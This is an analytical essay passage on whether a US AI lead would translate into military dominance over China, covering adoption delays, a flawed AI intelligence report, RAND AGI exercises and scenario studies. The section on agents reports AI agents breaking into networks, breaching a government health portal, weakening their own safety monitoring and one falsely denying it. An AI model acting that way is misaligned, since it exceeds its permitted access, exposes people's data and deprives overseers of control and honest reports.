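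American aircraft were in the air and armed troops were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

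One source said the report "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) went further and argued that the incident could have led to human extinction. The known facts don't support a claim that strong. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China would still have had to choose how to respond.

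The 1993 *Yinhe* incident is also a precedent, though it did not involve AI. The United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious but did not go to war.

In 2026, AI made a false conclusion faster to produce and more convincing, because the same tool reached the conclusion and then wrote it up in the format that officers were used to trusting. A human check caught the error this time, but only after the aircraft had taken off. According to CNN, military organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for checking the results.

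### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The chatbot gave a wrong answer, but agents can also take actions that nobody asked for, which is a bigger problem for an armed force that wants AI to act without supervision. Sam Biddle writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated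 routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

None of these agents was working for an army. But a commander could tell one to map an enemy's supply network and stay out of its nuclear command system. If the agent entered that system anyway, the enemy could not know that nobody had ordered it to, and might conclude that a first strike was coming. Even if only one task in 10,000 went beyond its instructions, an armed force that ran 100,000 tasks a day would have ten such incidents daily.

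Reliability limits the value of an AI lead because it determines how much a commander can delegate. Requiring people to approve every action keeps them in control but slows the force to their speed, while letting AI agents act alone is faster but means accepting their errors. A more capable model that oversteps just as often could do more damage each time, so the side with the lead can't assume that better capability test scores will allow it to delegate more.

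### Why an AI general would still need local commanders

Burdette and colleagues expect mission command to survive even very capable AI, because headquarters and local units each have information that the other lacks and could not work out by reasoning alone. For example, a company commander can see that a bridge is too weak for tanks, while headquarters knows that the reserves behind the company are six hours late.

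With perfect communications, every unit could send what it knew to a single AI that ran the battle. The argument for letting units decide for themselves therefore depends on the enemy being able to disrupt communications, which the jamming in Ukraine makes easy to believe. Constant transmission also helps the enemy find the sender. A unit that stays silent to survive has to make its own decisions, whether a person or a machine commands it.

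A drone without a connection can't use the models in which the United States leads, because they run in large data centres. It has to use a model that fits on a small chip, and the US advantage there may be larger or smaller than the published figure of six to nine months. China is good at making small, efficient models and cheap electronics, so the full US lead may not carry over to drones at the front.

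### Whether war or AI will shorten the delay

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give general reasons to expect continuing delays in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects more than the technology will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

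The military record fits the article's argument fairly well, though the article isn't specifically about armed forces. A drone either hits a moving truck or misses, so engineers can test the software thousands of times and improve it. Working out what a ship is carrying from a few scraps of intelligence is much more open-ended, and the chatbot failed at it. The most important decisions in a war, such as an enemy's decision to surrender or escalate, come up too rarely for anyone to train a model on the results.

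War might speed up organisations. Ukraine and Russia changed frequencies in weeks, while the average large American programme takes more than 12 years. People who expect an AI lead to be decisive can reasonably argue that a government in a race for its survival would behave more like Ukraine than like the Air Force in May 2026. But Ukraine was slow with fibre-optic drones, which shows that pressure doesn't remove the delay when a force needs factories and retrained people as well as software.

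AI might also do the work of adoption, such as writing the software that Replicator lacked, training crews in simulators and adapting a jammer overnight. It could have written the Air Force's one-page order in seconds, but that would not have saved seven weeks if most of the time went on deciding what the order should say and getting people to approve it. To save that time, the Air Force would have to let AI make the decisions or let fewer people object. The false report about the ship got as far as it did because people trusted AI's work before anyone had checked it properly.

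A long delay doesn't by itself cancel an AI lead, since the rival faces delays too. What matters is the difference:

lead in the field = AI lead + rival's adoption lag − leader's adoption lag

If the United States led China in AI by seven months but took 24 months to adopt a capability while China took 17, both militaries would field it at the same time. If China took 30 months, the United States would field it 13 months earlier.

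## Exercises and expert judgement

No country has fielded AGI, so nobody knows how long the United States or China would take to turn it into military strength. Some researchers have run exercises in which experienced people respond to an imagined AGI crisis, or asked experts what they expect. These methods can show what informed people believe and what they might advise a president to do, but they cannot settle technical questions, such as whether a new sensor could find a submarine.

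### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND runs a series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". By October 2025 it had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The scenarios included economic disruption, a cyber surprise and a robot insurgency. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

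Players play senior American officials. In the robot scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, the players formed the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A person playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group must agree on what to recommend.

The scenario closest to the question of a decisive lead is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report running six times. It has two turns:

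1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American AI company asks for direct government support, because its system has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, which may be hard. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable". Players also discussed what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to classified data.

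The group disagreed more about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Players who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

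### Why this belief matters so much

A simple calculation shows how this one belief can change a recommendation. Suppose an attack on a rival's data centres has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it from reaching AGI first, and a 20 per cent chance of starting a war twice as bad as permanent domination by the rival. Let q be the probability that reaching AGI first leads to permanent domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1, the attack is worthwhile only if

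0.5q > 0.2 × 2

which means that q must be above 0.8. An adviser who is 90 per cent sure of a decisive advantage would attack, and one who is 50 per cent sure would not, even if they agreed about everything else.

Weisiger argues that policymakers who share his doubts about AGI's military value have little reason to race in secret or attack first. The race becomes destabilising if leaders expect AGI to have a larger and more immediate effect than it really would.

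Two Moonshots is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence that the belief caused the advice. Players who already favoured a hard line on China may also have found a first-mover advantage easier to believe in. They also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly. A better test would randomly give some groups an intelligence report saying that the advantage would last and others one saying that it would fade. Six runs of average size would involve only about 80 people, which is too few to measure the effect precisely.

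Their advice also depended on what each of them meant by AGI, and published definitions vary a good deal:

| Source | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can |
| RAND Europe | AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful mental work |
| CNAS | AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks |

The second definition comes from a 2025 paper by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations on AGI and Europe's readiness for it. An AI that could do most office work but couldn't help a submarine designer might meet this definition and would probably meet CNAS's, but not the first. The strongest claims about military dominance are about superintelligence, which none of the three definitions requires. Experts can therefore disagree about whether AGI would be decisive because they have different systems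 in mind.

### Eight futures, two with one state on top

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight possible futures. In four, several actors race closely to develop AGI, and in the other four one actor leads. Each group includes one future in which the United States gains power, one in which its rivals do, one in which both lose power, and one in which AGI development stops.

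Only two of the eight futures leave a single state dominant. Pavel and colleagues wrote one story for each combination and chose stories for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the proportion is not an estimate of probability. The conditions they attach to those two futures are more informative than their number.

| | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant state | United States | China |
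| What AI favours | Attackers, especially in cyberspace | Governments with centralised control |
| How the state gets ahead | Close partnership between companies and government, huge data centres, little dependence on other countries | Wide use of AI across society, industrial robots, exports of surveillance technology |
| What holds the rival back | Too few chips, or no way to steal American models | Unemployment, disinformation and unrest at home |
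| Size of the lead | More than a year in creating AGI, and years in using it | Not given in months |

The first of these futures also requires the United States to keep its AI under control. Several of its conditions don't hold in 2026. The published American lead is less than a year, the Pentagon has spent much of the year in a dispute with a leading AI company, and it isn't clear that AI will favour attackers in cyberspace once defenders use it well.

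The New '90s is also less extreme than Aschenbrenner's forecast. AGI brings growing benefits to the American armed forces, but nothing in the scenario removes a rival's nuclear weapons. In the other future, China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East without using a new weapon, while the United States deals with problems at home.

A third future is more relevant to military advantage. If AGI helps defence as much as attack, Pavel and colleagues think it need not upset the military balance, although the United States and its allies could still gain by adopting it faster. But they doubt even this gain, because a "fast follower" might get the same benefits without having been first, unless a shortage of computing power kept it from catching up.

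In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the most violent of the eight stories, China sees the American lead growing, fears permanent decline and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. They note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. In this story, China's beliefs about AGI's value could lead to war even if those beliefs were wrong.

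Pavel and colleagues tested early versions of their scenarios in 26 interviews. They sought prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI, especially people who had written about all three. These people know the debate well, but are also more likely than most to think that AGI matters for world politics. The researchers acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, whose focus on technical questions may have shaped the results. AI experts also aren't necessarily good judges of military questions, such as whether radar satellites can track a missile launcher.

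The questions also limit what the interviews can show. Interviewers asked which outcomes were most likely and most desirable, including one in which a single country or alliance controlled AGI and protected itself while the others were left out. They didn't ask how large a lead would have to be to win a war or disarm a nuclear power. Pavel and colleagues summarise the main themes without saying how many people expected each outcome. They report that the experts generally disliked describing the future as the United States simply "winning" or "losing".

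### What AGI would have to do to become power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, takes the arrival of AGI as given and asks how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. Stokes calls the method "informed speculation". The report identifies five mechanisms:

- AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one state more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
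- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape control or pursue the wrong goals on a large scale, which might harm the state that built it.
- It could have political effects that follow from all of these changes.

Dumbacher puts the second mechanism first, arguing that AGI could change international security most acutely through information.

Stokes argues that possessing AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at an acceptable cost compared with the alternatives. AGI might sometimes fail that test, and then it would not convert into power.

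Military AI has to be compared with the alternatives, which is a demanding test because an alternative may be very simple. Ukrainian software that guides a drone on its final approach gets around jamming, but so does a fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI. Even a much better guidance system would have to be worth its price compared with a cable as well as with an ordinary radio.

Cost also depends on how the rival responds. Suppose an AGI designs a seabed sensor that can monitor 100 square kilometres and costs $1 million to build and install. Covering 3 million square kilometres would take 30,000 sensors and cost $30 billion, which the United States could afford. If the rival then made its submarines quiet enough to halve the sensors' range, each sensor would cover only a quarter of the area, and the total cost would rise to $120 billion.

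Stokes's argument is probably strongest for conventional weapons, which armed forces buy in large numbers and replace often. A state might spend almost any amount on a disarming strike if it thought it could safely escape nuclear retaliation, so the main obstacle would be making the strike work. The mechanisms may also reinforce one another, since faster economic growth would make costly weapons easier to afford.

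Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, expects more from AGI itself and sees it as an asymmetric weapon that goes beyond even the nuclear precedent. In an imagined timeline, the US government takes emergency powers in 2027 to seize control of OpenAI's AGI and similar systems, and rapid technological progress follows. But the American monopoly ends that same year, when China announces its own AGI after stealing from American laboratories and reverse-engineering their work.

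### Whether to stop a rival that is about to succeed

*Superpowers and AGI* divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. But the phases may blur, because AGI could arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. That would make an attack on a rival's programme even harder to time.

Stokes nevertheless wants Washington to examine the option. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reported that he also called for espionage and cyber options. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reported that he called strikes on Chinese data centres the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He formally recommends an exercise to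 test when and how the United States might intervene. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China gets it first.

Stokes's position complicates the pattern in Two Moonshots, because he doubts that AGI leads automatically to dominance but still wants plans for extreme measures. These views are compatible, since a government can plan for something it thinks unlikely if the loss would be large enough. He also recommends talks with China. In May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for discussing AI.

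### What Chinese texts say

China's official writing on future war treats AI as important but doesn't claim that it will be decisive. The 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The CNAS report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, describes some Chinese military thinkers who go further and expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. These claims are about how wars will be fought, not about whether a lead of several months would let one nuclear power overcome another.

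Chinese officers' writings and white papers are an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders believe. Officers may write confidently about a new technology because they want funding for it, and white papers are partly written for foreign readers. The experts in SIPRI's study of Chinese technical journals were more cautious, worrying that military AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

Stokes finds that China is taking a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches to AGI. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never. If that is right, the $200 billion crash programme in Two Moonshots is a useful test of American reactions but a poor description of current Chinese policy. Because all the players took American roles, the exercise could not show how Chinese officials would have responded to the players' recommendations.

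### Preparing to come second

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, two of Burdette's co-authors on the RAND study of AI and future warfare, think belief in a lasting advantage is itself dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they argue that an all-out race based on that belief would seriously threaten American security. Their alternative draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union more stable.

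In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to fire as soon as it sees a warning. By the same logic, a country that could cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack that rival's data centres or to cut corners in its own research. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. They neither ask the United States to slow down nor offer a plan for winning the race.

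Resilience helps if China reaches AGI first, if both countries reach it at about the same time, or if AGI turns out to be less useful in war than people expect. A strategy that depends on winning the race helps much less if the race is close or if AGI gives the winner little military advantage.

The plan is weakest if Aschenbrenner is right that a superintelligent rival could disable every defence within weeks, because no defences would be left to ride out the rival's lead. A government could prepare for a less extreme lead and still try to stay ahead, but the two aims compete for money and engineers.

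Some scholars favour faster AGI development. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by that University of Pennsylvania centre and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could make the strategic rivalry more stable. The wider debate is so divided that Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, set out to turn what they call polarized arguments into concrete strategies. A government can therefore find well-informed experts who support racing, restraint or preparing to come second, and it can't decide between these options by counting the experts on each side.
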